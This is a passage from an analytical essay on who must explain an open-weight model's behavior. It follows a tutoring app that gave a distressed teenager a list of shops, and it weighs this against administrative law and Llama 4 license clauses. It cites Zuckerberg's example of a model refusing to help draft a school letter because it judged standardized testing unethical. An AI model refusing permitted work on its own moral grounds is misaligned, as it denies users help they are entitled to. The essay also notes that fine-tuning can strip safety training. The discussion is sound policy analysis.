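The tutoring company can still explain its decision to use the model. A school that assigns a textbook can't explain why the author wrote each sentence, but it should be able to say why it chose the book and whether a teacher read it first. Similarly, the company could tell the parents that it tested the app with 200 messages from imaginary students in distress, found that the app handled 190 well, and added a filter because of the other ten. If it tested nothing, it should explain why.

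This works for behavior that a sensible company would think to test, and a company that serves teenagers should certainly think of distress. It works less well for defaults that a small company has no reason to suspect, such as a refusal to discuss a particular event in Chinese history. The company might first hear of the refusal from a customer. It could then explain what it planned to do, but only the developer could say whether anyone had intended the refusal.

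### Asking the developer

Meta could explain much of what the tutoring company can't. It decided how much safety training the model received and which answers that training rewarded. It also decided to publish the weights, knowing it couldn't take them back. Meta acknowledged this in July 2026 when it signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models. The signatories accepted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A developer that can't correct a default later has more reason to explain it when it releases the model.

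The developer's choices also reach far more people than any one deployer's. Lazar makes this point with COMPAS, a program that American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company behind it could tell its engineers to use a different definition of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Previously, an individual could have that much influence only through the proper legislative or judicial process. Similarly, if Meta trains a model to treat ambiguous messages as practical requests, every product built on it may start out doing the same.

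Developers can object that they don't know what people will build. One researcher told Widder and Nafus that his work was like making the equipment that makes pipe. Somebody else buys the equipment and uses the pipe for gun barrels, and he saw no way to stop that "because I didn't make the gun". Small research groups might also stop releasing their models if they had to answer for every later product.

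But a chat model, unlike pipe-making equipment, has a way of responding to a distressed teenager from the day of its release. The developer can explain that response without foreseeing a chemistry app, because people may send such messages to any product that accepts free text. They will also ask about politics and whether they are talking to a person. A developer could publish its reasons for these defaults once instead of answering thousands of families separately.

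Some defaults have no reasons behind them because nobody chose them. A developer can say so, which would help a deployer decide what to test. Lazar asks which rules the people in charge applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and whether a small change would have produced a different result. He does not ask for a technical account of how the network produces each answer, which even experts can't give. A developer with few staff could probably answer Lazar's questions for its main defaults in several pages.

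The developer's explanation is no longer enough once someone else changes the model. Suppose Meta trained its model to respond to signs of distress with concern and a crisis line, and the fine-tuner weakened that behavior by training the model on lesson transcripts. Meta could tell the parents what the original model would probably have said, but not why the app said something else.

### Dividing the duty among the companies

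The obvious compromise is for each company to answer for its own choices. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The business using the system would remain primarily responsible, but regulators would give more attention to the system's suppliers.

For the tutoring app, Meta would explain the model's default response to signs of distress. The fine-tuner would explain why it chose those lesson transcripts and say whether it checked the model's safety afterward. The host would describe any filter it ran. The tutoring company would explain its instruction to the model and why it considered the finished app suitable for sixteen-year-olds.

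Each company would also have to give the others the information they need. Partnership on AI recommends that developers document a model's intended uses, limitations and safe ways to build on it for downstream companies. It warns that responsibility can otherwise fall "through the cracks". A fine-tuner that notices more unsafe answers after training should tell the tutoring company, which may otherwise not find out until a student receives one.

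The parents might still end up with four partial explanations and no answer. Perhaps the fine-tuning made the model slightly less likely to mention a crisis line, and the instruction to give brief, practical answers then stopped it from mentioning one at all. Each company could give a reasonable account of its own decision, although none had decided that the app should reply with a list of shops.

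Dividing the duty might reinforce the attitude that Widder and Nafus criticize. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their concern that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control and may ignore harm elsewhere. A rule that each company answers for its own part could officially permit this.

Widder and Nafus prefer what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls "located accountability". People would use the partial knowledge they have and build closer working relationships with others in the chain, rather than try to anticipate every misuse with a checklist. A fine-tuner following this advice would ask the tutoring company who its students were before choosing the training data. That seems sensible for two companies with a contract, but Meta has no such relationship with most people who download its weights.

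A better way to help the parents is to make one company responsible for answering them. The tutoring company is the best candidate because it deals with the family and can test the finished app, which combines the other companies' choices. It would gather what the others had disclosed, explain how the reply came about as far as it could, and admit what it didn't know. This would be close to Lazar's view that accountability requires people to identify what each human decision-maker contributed to an outcome.

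The tutoring company would still depend on the others' cooperation. It could require the fine-tuner by contract to keep its test results and hand them over, but it could hardly negotiate the same terms with Meta and would have to rely on whatever Meta had published. Constant change among companies and data flows also complicates accountability in algorithmic supply chains, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell. By the time the parents complained, the tutoring company might have switched hosts, and the fine-tuner might have gone out of business.

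### The argument for letting others choose

Someone might reply that the developer has already given the best possible reason by publishing the weights. People disagree about how a model should behave, so a developer should let them change the model instead of imposing one set of values on everyone. Versions of this argument appeared in a public dispute over open weights in the summer of 2026.

The dispute began with American concern about Chinese models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese developers. On July 24, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed the open letter against restricting open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026). By August 3 more than 270 organizations had signed, including OpenAI and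 Google, according to Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

The signatories argued that open weights let customers adapt models to their own needs, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They asked policymakers to keep the frontier "plural", by which they mainly meant that many companies should compete. They did not argue that models should reflect many different values.

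Mark Zuckerberg argued on August 10 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that no single system can serve everyone's values at once, because people want different things and would make different tradeoffs. He therefore rejected the idea of alignment as a way for a developer to enforce its own values. As an example, he described a leading model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. He wrote that Meta wants AI agents to share "a person's goals and values, not our company's".

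Zuckerberg does not discuss who owes an explanation for a model's behavior, but his argument could apply to that question. If no reason for a default would satisfy everyone, a developer could justify it by pointing out that people who object can replace it. This is fairly persuasive where reasonable people disagree. A religious school and a secular one might want different answers about the origin of morality, and neither should need Meta's approval.

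Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on them. His main concern was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they released the weights. Open weights mattered more to his secondary concern, which included cyberattacks and biological attacks, because it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted the signatories' claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle such questions before a release.

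Both sides had commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, noted that closed developers could benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had warned that the largest companies could use safety rules to keep out competitors. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. Nvidia sells the chips on which many people run such models. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't determine whether choice can justify a model's behavior.

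### Who gets to choose, and how often they do

The argument from choice is harder to apply to the tutoring app because the student who receives the answers did not choose the model and probably could not name it. Zuckerberg writes mostly about a personal agent that follows its own user's values. Publishing the weights gives the choice to whoever runs the model. At home that may be the user, but in the app it is the tutoring company.

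Lazar raises a similar objection to companies that rely on users' consent to their terms. People who share their data may also reveal something about others who have not agreed, and they have no authority to accept that loss of privacy on others' behalf. He adds that consent justifies little unless people have a reasonable alternative. The tutoring company likewise can't accept risks on its students' behalf when it downloads a model, though it can accept risks to its own business.

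Many deployers never change the model, though they are free to. Partnership on AI notes that fine-tuning may or may not occur. Companies usually pick an existing model to save work, and if it seems good enough, they have little reason to examine its defaults. Meta appears to expect this, since it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release. That training would have been largely wasted if every deployer replaced the model's behavior.

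Zuckerberg also accepts some limits on individual choice. He supports "important legal and safety boundaries" and wants the leading AI systems to "encode our values", by which he means American and democratic ones. Those limits and values may be good, but somebody at Meta still has to decide what they require of a model. People's disagreement about values can't explain why Meta drew a boundary where it did.

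A defender of open weights could reply that every model must have some defaults, and that it is better if people can change them. If Meta had not released the weights, the tutoring company would have had fewer ways to adjust the model. Competition may also help the family, since they can look for an app whose model behaves differently.

The argument from choice is a good reason to publish weights, but it doesn't justify any particular behavior. A national government may have good reasons to let towns set their own speed limits, but a town that chooses 50 miles an hour outside a school still has to defend that limit. The argument is also weakest on the parents' question. Hardly anyone thinks a list of shops is a good reply to a teenager who may be suicidal, so there is no disagreement about values for Meta to respect.

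### When a public agency lets someone else decide

American administrative law has dealt with a similar problem. When a legislature assigns a decision to an agency, the agency must normally give reasons for the result. The agency could avoid this duty by handing the decision to somebody else, so courts limit how far it can delegate.

The leading case is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to determine which parts of their networks established telephone companies had to share with new competitors, and to consider whether those competitors would be impaired without access.

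The FCC found that competitors throughout the country needed access to the switches that served homes and small businesses. But costs varied by market, and the FCC worried that a single national rule would be too broad, so it told state commissions to decide the exceptions. It gave them almost unlimited discretion to define the markets. A company that objected to a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling but had no assurance of getting one.

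The court required affirmative evidence that Congress had authorized an agency to hand over its authority to outsiders, partly because such delegation makes it harder to tell who is accountable. The FCC had argued that an agency may delegate unless Congress forbids it. The court accepted that presumption only for delegation to an agency's own subordinates, because the agency remains accountable for what they do.

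Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the opinion with bringing order to an area of law that he had found "a confusing mess" as a young law clerk. The state commissions were public bodies, but the court's concern about outsiders applies at least as strongly to private companies.

Agencies can still use private help. Telecommunications companies pay into an FCC fund that subsidizes phone and internet service, for example in rural areas. A private company administers the fund and projects how much money it will need. An organization called Consumers' Research challenged the arrangement, arguing among other things that the FCC had given government power to a private body.

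In *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2023), Judge Stewart, writing for a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel, described the company's role as "ministerial support" and upheld the arrangement. The Eleventh Circuit also upheld it in 2023, because the FCC "maintains control and oversight of all actions by the private entity". The full Fifth Circuit later disagreed with the panel.

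In June 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC 6–3. The majority reasoned that the company gives advice and does administrative work, while the FCC makes the final decisions. Critics doubt that this happens in practice. Reason Foundation's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*, a brief in the case, points out that the company's projections take effect automatically if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An authority that can overrule a private company but rarely checks its work does not really make the decisions, even if the law treats them as its own. Much the same is true of a deployer that could change a model's defaults but never looks at them.

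### Whether a license delegates anything

One could compare Meta to the FCC and the tutoring company to a state commission. On that view, Meta had the power to decide how the model should behave, passed that power to the company through the license, and kept no control over the result. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would then count against Meta.

The comparison fails because Congress gave the FCC authority to decide which of their networks companies had to share, while nobody gave Meta authority over how tutors talk to teenagers. The tutoring company didn't need Meta's permission to offer lessons or write its own software. The license only permits it to copy and change some files, and the company may not have needed even that permission if copyright doesn't protect model weights, as Henderson and Lemley suspect.

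Lazar's account of consent helps explain the difference. In one of his examples, someone lets a friend use their car while they are abroad. The owner's consent makes it acceptable for the friend to drive the car, but it gives the friend no authority over other people. When a town appoints litter constables, by contrast, the constables can give other people orders that they have some reason to obey. A model license is like permission to use the car. The deployer can use the model, but it doesn't act on the developer's behalf or exercise the developer's authority over anyone.

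Meta therefore can't say that the license passed its duty to explain on to the tutoring company, because it had no public duty of this kind to pass on. If Meta owes reasons for the model's defaults, that is because it chose those defaults and released them to many people, and letting others change the files doesn't undo that choice. The tutoring company likewise owes an explanation because of what it did with the model, whatever the license permits.

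The comparison with agencies works better in the other direction, because a deployer that leaves a default unchanged lets the developer decide part of how the deployer's product behaves. If a city does this with a benefits chatbot, it comes close to handing a public decision to a private body. The two FCC cases concern federal agencies, and other rules may apply to a city, but the reason for caution is the same. The city should decide, or at least approve, whether the chatbot discusses the mayor's record or refuses questions about residents' income, so that it can give residents a reason if they ask.

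A private tutoring company has more freedom because it doesn't exercise public authority, no court will review its choice of model, and the parents can take their child elsewhere. It could still learn from the agencies that relying on someone else's judgment doesn't end its own responsibility. It was free to accept Meta's default for messages about self-harm, but doing so made that default part of its own product.

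## Can an acceptable use policy justify anything?

American courts limit how far a government agency can delegate its decisions, and they also review the agency's reasons for the decisions it makes itself. No court would review Meta's acceptable use policy this way, because Meta is a private company. But judges have spent decades working out how a reasoned rule differs from an arbitrary one, and anyone can ask the same questions about a clause in a license.

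### What American law asks of an agency's rule

Section 553 of the US *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out how federal agencies make rules. An agency normally announces a proposed rule and lets interested people submit data, views or arguments. After considering these, it must include in the rule "a concise general statement" of its "basis and purpose". The purpose is what the agency wants the rule to achieve, and the basis is its grounds for thinking the rule will do so. Interested people can also petition the agency to issue, change or repeal a rule.

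The agency must also give its real reasons when it acts. The Supreme Court established this in two rulings called *Chenery*. In 1943 it rejected a decision of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the legal precedents the commission had cited didn't support the decision. The commission reached the same result, this time relying on its own experience, and in 1947 the Court upheld the new decision. An agency can therefore keep a rule whose first explanation failed, but it has to make a new decision.

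In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this principle to DACA, a program that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. In 2017 the acting secretary of homeland security ended the program, giving only one reason, that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with that explanation, her successor added policy reasons, such as sending a message about enforcement. The Court refused to consider them, explaining that the public needs to be able to respond to an agency's reasons in time and to trust that lawyers didn't choose them later to win a case.

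The remaining test concerns evidence and alternatives. In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the highway safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency dropped the rule because carmakers planned to install belts that people could detach. But it still considered airbags effective, and it had not written one sentence about requiring airbags alone. The Court held that the agency's doubts about the belts couldn't explain why it had given up on airbags.

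The Court also faulted the agency's treatment of automatic belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. The agency could reasonably doubt that these drivers were typical, but it had overlooked that a manual belt needs fastening on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working once someone reattaches it.

These tests leave agencies much freedom. The Court does not require an agency to consider every conceivable alternative. An agency can also act on uncertain evidence if it explains what evidence it has, but merely citing "substantial uncertainty" is not enough. A rule can pass all three tests and still be unwise, because judges are not supposed to substitute their own judgment for the agency's.

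The duty may not last in its present form, which requires the people who made a rule to have given a reason for it themselves. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, points out that the Court relied on part of the duty in a unanimous 2025 decision, but that the Act's text provides little support for such a demanding version. In 1935 the Court upheld an agency's action because the agency's lawyer argued that it might have had a plausible justification. Almost any license clause would pass that older test, since a competent lawyer can think of a reason for nearly anything.

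### Three Llama clauses under these tests

Clause 2a of Meta's Llama 4 policy bans military uses under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm. The heading states the ban's purpose but gives no basis for it. Clegg's public reasons for letting American defense agencies use Llama don't provide one either, because they defend an exception to the ban.

The military ban is hardest to justify when compared with narrower alternatives. The risk of death is a good reason to ban using a language model to choose targets, but a poor reason to ban using it for army payroll. The agency in *State Farm* made a similar mistake when it used a problem with one part of a rule to discard the whole rule. Meta had narrower bans to consider, since the restrictions that McDuff and colleagues catalogued distinguish between deploying weapons, building them and military surveillance. Meta evidently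 knew about harmless military uses, because Clegg had mentioned aircraft maintenance.

The exclusion of the European Union has no heading or stated purpose. Meta did at least raise its regulatory concerns in advance, telling Axios about them two months before the exclusion first appeared. But few people reading the Llama 4 policy nine months after that interview would have known about it. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* said only that the exclusion "seems to be motivated by" the AI Act, although Axios had reported that data protection law was the bigger difficulty.

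Meta drew the exclusion fairly narrowly. It covers only multimodal models and doesn't apply to people who use finished products, so Meta had probably considered some alternatives. But Meta didn't explain those alternatives, or discuss European companies that had built products on earlier Llama models and expected to use the next one. In the DACA case, the U.S. Supreme Court faulted the Department of Homeland Security for failing to consider whether people had reasonably relied on the program.

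Clause 1h, on removing safety measures, is oddly placed under a heading about violating the law or other people's rights, since someone who removes a model's refusals on a home computer may have violated neither. Meta doesn't seem to have given a reason when it added the clause. It later explained the extra safety training in Muse Spark Open by saying that the weights may be the only safeguard protecting people. That would have been a good reason for the clause, but Meta gave it eighteen months after the Llama 4 policy and for a different model.

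The 2023 fine-tuning study of Llama 2 was available as evidence for clause 1h. It supports having some rule, but not one limited to intentional removal of safeguards. Meta could have required fine-tuners to repeat its safety tests, or exempted researchers who study how safeguards fail. Klyman reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their use policies disproportionately against research.

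| Clause | Basis and purpose | Reasons given at the time | Evidence and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military ban (2a) | A general purpose in the heading; no basis | Only the heading | None discussed, although narrower bans existed |
| EU exclusion | None in the policy | Yes, in a statement to Axios; not repeated in the Llama 4 policy | None discussed, although the narrow scope suggests that Meta considered some |
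| Ban on removing safety measures (1h) | A heading that doesn't fit the clause | None found | None discussed; the clause omits accidental removal |

None of the three clauses passes every test, which leaves someone who doubts a clause with very little to examine. Meta could probably have fixed this with a page of explanation for each, so the results don't show that the clauses are bad rules.

### A ban on a use doesn't explain an answer

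If Meta wrote those pages and also explained its ban on promoting self-harm, the parents of the sixteen-year-old would learn why people may not use Llama 4 for that purpose, but not why the tutoring app replied with a list of shops.

Klyman raises a related problem with using such a ban to assign responsibility. Holding users responsible may be fair if they set out to spread material that encourages self-harm, but it makes little sense when a vulnerable person turns to a model for help, since that person can hardly be responsible for what the model writes back.

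The reason for banning a use can sometimes also explain a model's behavior. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that it had removed some erotic content from the training data because the content violated its usage policies. It also trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. If a developer trains a model to refuse to write malware because its policy forbids malware, the reason for the ban explains most of the refusal. The reason for a ban on self-harm content explains much less of the model's behavior, because refusing is only part of a good reply.

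Meta could reply that nobody should read the use policy in isolation. Agencies, too, put most of their reasoning outside the rule itself, in a statement that can be many times longer. Meta's developer site lists a developer use guide and a section called Llama Protections in the same menu as its models. Large developers also publish safety frameworks, and Patience (2026) reports in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta has announced an independent board structure to govern its model releases.

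This is a fair reply, since it shouldn't matter which document contains a reason. But the documents have to address the behavior in question, and people have to be able to find them. The Llama 4 policy mentions neither the guide nor the protections. Safety frameworks mostly concern catastrophic risks, and a board that approves a release doesn't have to explain how the model talks to teenagers. Meta's guidelines for the Llama 2 annotators came much closer to explaining the model's answers.

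### Who can object to a clause

People can comment on an agency's proposed rule even if it will not bind them. A family living beside a factory, for example, can object to a rule that applies only to the factory. Acceptable use policies have no public comment stage, and Klyman notes that developers write them without input from users or outside partners.

A comment period might have caught some of the resulting problems. Klyman describes a robotics company that uses Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. The company might be breaking Meta's rule on heavy machinery, a term that Meta doesn't define. Restrictions on drug-related content can also hinder services that follow best practice by helping people use drugs more safely. Meta may never have meant to stop either group, but neither had a chance to point out the problem before Meta published its rules.

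At the end of the Llama 4 policy, Meta lists addresses for reporting problems with the model, risky content it has generated, security bugs, and violations of the policy. The parents could report the list of shops as risky content. The FAQ explains that an organization can also ask Meta to permit a prohibited use. But Meta doesn't offer a procedure for asking it to change or repeal a clause, or promise a reasoned answer to anyone who tries.

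The Llama 4 license has a provision for people who receive the model inside a finished product, but it only exempts them from the requirement that very large companies request a separate license. So Meta considered these people when it wrote the license, but as possible licensees.

Meta's defenders can point out that a company that dislikes the terms can choose another model. A defense contractor that objects to clause 2a can download Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, whereas a carmaker couldn't pick a different highway safety agency. Competition puts some pressure on Meta to drop restrictions that make no sense, and is a good reason to expect less explanation from Meta than from a government agency.

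This reply is a good one only when it is made to licensees. The contractor can choose a model whose policy doesn't ban military use, but the people an army might harm with that model have no say in the choice.

### Agreement in place of reasons

An agency has to defend its rules partly because they bind people who never agreed to them, whereas a contract binds people because they agreed. A company that accepts the Llama 4 license has promised to follow the military ban even if the ban is foolish, and Meta doesn't have to show that it isn't. The promise gives the company a reason to comply, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to think the ban is right.

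Accepting a policy may also involve little real consent. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Boilerplate* (2013) that it is misleading to say that people consent to standard terms that hardly anyone reads and nobody can change. She also worried that companies use such terms to deprive millions of people at once of rights that a legislature had given them, such as the right to sue in court.

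Radin's first point fits a programmer who clicks "accept" to download Llama better than it fits a bank whose lawyers spend a week on the license. Her concern about lost rights applies better to Meta's limit on liability than to its list of prohibited uses. The ban on military use, for example, takes little away, because nobody had a legal right to receive Llama 4 from Meta for that purpose.

In a 2018 article called "Digital Constitutionalism", Nicolas Suzor, who studies internet regulation, compared the terms of service of 14 social media platforms with the values of the rule of law. He asked whether the platforms governed by consent, had clear, stable and equally applied rules, and enforced those rules fairly. The platforms did poorly. Suzor attributed this to contract law, which governs these terms but was not designed to protect such values.

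The Llama 4 policy only partly meets these standards. Anyone can read the list of prohibited uses, but Meta announced an exception for some armed forces without adding it to the policy. The policy also refers readers to "the most recent copy", which Meta could change. However, Meta has far less power over people who download its models than a platform has over its users, because it can't delete the weights from someone's computer the way Facebook can close an account. Suzor's criticism is therefore more serious for the hosted services of Mistral or OpenAI.

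A contract can include reasons. Business contracts often begin with the parties' aims, and DeepSeek's old license had a preamble about balancing openness and responsibility. Exceptions within a clause can also reveal some reasoning. One restriction that McDuff and colleagues found bans medical advice from unaccredited systems, unless a medical professional oversees the use or the use is part of supervised internal research. The drafter had evidently thought about when such advice would be dangerous.

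By comparison, the Llama 4 policy opens with Meta's statement that it is "committed to promoting safe and fair use" of its tools. That sentence would fit any list of prohibitions, much as the highway safety agency could have cited "substantial uncertainty" to justify dropping almost any rule. Meta could write a better sentence without changing the policy's legal form.

### Why lawyers might leave the reasons out

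Klyman argues that developers write their policies largely to reduce their own risks. If so, that would help explain why the policies give so few reasons for their rules. A stated purpose can narrow a ban. If Meta wrote that clause 2a exists to prevent deaths, an army dentist could argue that it doesn't cover appointment reminders. Citing a study of how easily its safety training fails would also show that a developer knew about the problem, which could matter if someone sued.

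A self-interested motive doesn't make a rule unreasonable. In a partial dissent in *State Farm*, Justice William Rehnquist argued that a newly elected administration could reassess a rule in light of its own philosophy, as long as it stayed within the law. Similarly, Meta could write that it excludes Europeans because it can't predict how regulators will treat its training data. People could check that claim and ask Meta to lift the exclusion if the law became clearer. Self-interest becomes a problem when it leads the company to give a nobler reason than the real one, or no reason.

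### Whether a private company should meet an agency's standard

Perhaps this asks too much of a company, since even agencies don't always have to meet the standard. The rulemaking section of the United States Code exempts matters relating to public contracts, grants and benefits, and the government's military and foreign affairs functions, so an agency that licensed a language model by contract might not have to invite comments on the terms. Pierce wants the President to have a duty to give reasons too, but concedes that no statute imposes one.

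One developer whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed lacked the resources to adapt a license, let alone defend each clause in writing. If small research groups had to produce the kind of record an agency does to justify their policies, many would probably drop their use restrictions or stop releasing models.

So the reply is right about the law and about small developers, but it doesn't follow that a large developer should give no reasons. The three tests are also ordinary questions to ask an employer or a school about a rule: what is it for, is that the real reason, and did you consider anything else? Meta has the resources to answer them in a few sentences per clause, and thousands of companies have to follow its terms. It could skip the formal comment period and still give people an address for objections.

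### The safety card and the revised license

Besides their safety card, Chae and colleagues propose a standard use policy and a version of Apache 2.0 that makes the policy binding.

The parents would learn more from the card than from any current license. A developer would list each stage of safety training and say whether the feedback came from people or from another model. In a section on self-harm, the developer would tick boxes to show whether the model refuses requests for suicide methods, responds supportively to someone in crisis and suggests emergency resources where appropriate. It would also say whether anyone had tested these behaviors. A fine-tuner would have to repeat the tests and update the card, so the tutoring company could see whether the chemistry lessons had weakened the model's responses.

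These facts describe the model's behavior, but the card has no place to explain why the developer wanted that behavior. It lists "behavioral expectations" among the topics it doesn't cover and refers readers to the acceptable use policy for them. A parent who followed the reference would find the same list of prohibited uses as before.

One small part of the card could lead developers to give reasons, because it requires them to say whether the prohibitions in their use policies match the risks on the card and to explain any inconsistency. If developers took this seriously, they would have to connect each ban to something they had learned about the model, much as *State Farm* requires an agency to connect its decision to the facts. But a developer could also tick "yes" without giving any reasons.

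Chae and colleagues consider the objection that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people. They reply that their documents are for technically capable companies, not individual consumers. That seems right, so the parents would depend on the tutoring company to read the card and explain it to them.

The revised license adds legal force to the acceptable use policy but doesn't justify it. A new section 10 requires users to follow an attached policy and lets the developer end the license immediately after a serious breach. The section doesn't require the developer to explain its decision or hear the user's side. Chae and colleagues attach Meta's Llama 4 policy instead of writing their own because, they say, it "aligns well with current industry standards". An industry standard shows that other companies have the same rule, and some may have copied it.

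Their choice is also hard to reconcile with a view they describe elsewhere in the paper, drawing on Klyman, that restrictions on conduct are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on exploiting children easily meets these conditions. The ban on military uses doesn't, because many people support their country's armed forces. The ban on removing "safety measures" also fails, because it is unclear what those measures are. If other developers adopted the revised license as drafted, they would spread the same unexplained clauses.

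### Standard clauses

McDuff and colleagues propose a tool that generates licenses. A developer would say what it is releasing, such as a model or source code, and choose restrictions from menus arranged by subject. The tool would show the license as the developer built it. Some basic restrictions, which the researchers selected by analyzing existing licenses, would be mandatory.

If developers shared the same clauses, hosts could enforce them more easily and users would be more likely to remember them. Klyman gives the example of Amazon's cloud service, which offered models from seven developers, including Amazon. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories of prohibited use.

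But standardizing clauses doesn't justify them, and menus of clauses could make the problem worse, because a developer that can add a ban with one click has even less need to think about whether its model requires it. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that standardization involves value judgments about which behaviors are riskier. Choosing the mandatory clauses from existing licenses mostly carries over the judgments of whoever wrote those licenses.

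With a small change, the tool could prompt developers to state the purpose of each restriction they select and the fact about the model that supports it, then print the answers in the license. For McDuff and colleagues' translation system, that fact would be its error rate. For restrictions that hardly depend on the model, such as a ban on harassment, the organization behind the standard could publish one explanation and invite comments on it. Small developers could then adopt these restrictions without writing the justification themselves.

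### One clause, rewritten

The author wrote the version of clause 1h below to illustrate how a ban on removing safety measures might look with reasons included. Meta has not agreed to any of it.

> **1h. Protections against serious harm.** You may not deliberately change Llama 4 so that it helps people kill or seriously injure others or abuse children, or so that it encourages people to harm themselves. Annex A describes the responses this clause protects. Researchers may remove these protections to study them if they do not release the altered model. If you fine-tune Llama 4 for any other reason, you must repeat the tests in Annex A before you release it or offer it to users, and publish the results. We include this clause because we cannot monitor or recall the model once people have downloaded it, and the training in its weights may be the only protection a user has. In a 2023 study of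 Llama 2, even fine-tuning on ordinary instructions made harmful answers much more common. [Meta would add the study's figures and its own results for Llama 4.] We considered forbidding any change to the model's refusals, but rejected this because it would have prevented a hospital from correcting a model that refuses reasonable questions about drug doses. Anyone affected by the clause or the model may ask us to change the clause, whether or not they have accepted this license. We will publish the request and answer it with reasons within 60 days.

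A critic could find fault with this version, and making that possible is partly why it includes reasons. The study concerned accidental damage, so it supports the duty to repeat the tests better than it supports the ban. To justify the ban, Meta would need other evidence about people who remove refusals on purpose. A critic might also argue that publishing test results is too much to ask of a two-person company, and Meta would have to answer that objection.

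Annex A would be the hardest part to write. Meta would have to describe the model's response to someone in distress before it could protect that response, so the annex would be a short model behavior policy. The parents could compare it with the list of shops, but they would still need Meta's reasons for choosing the response in the annex, which the clause doesn't give.
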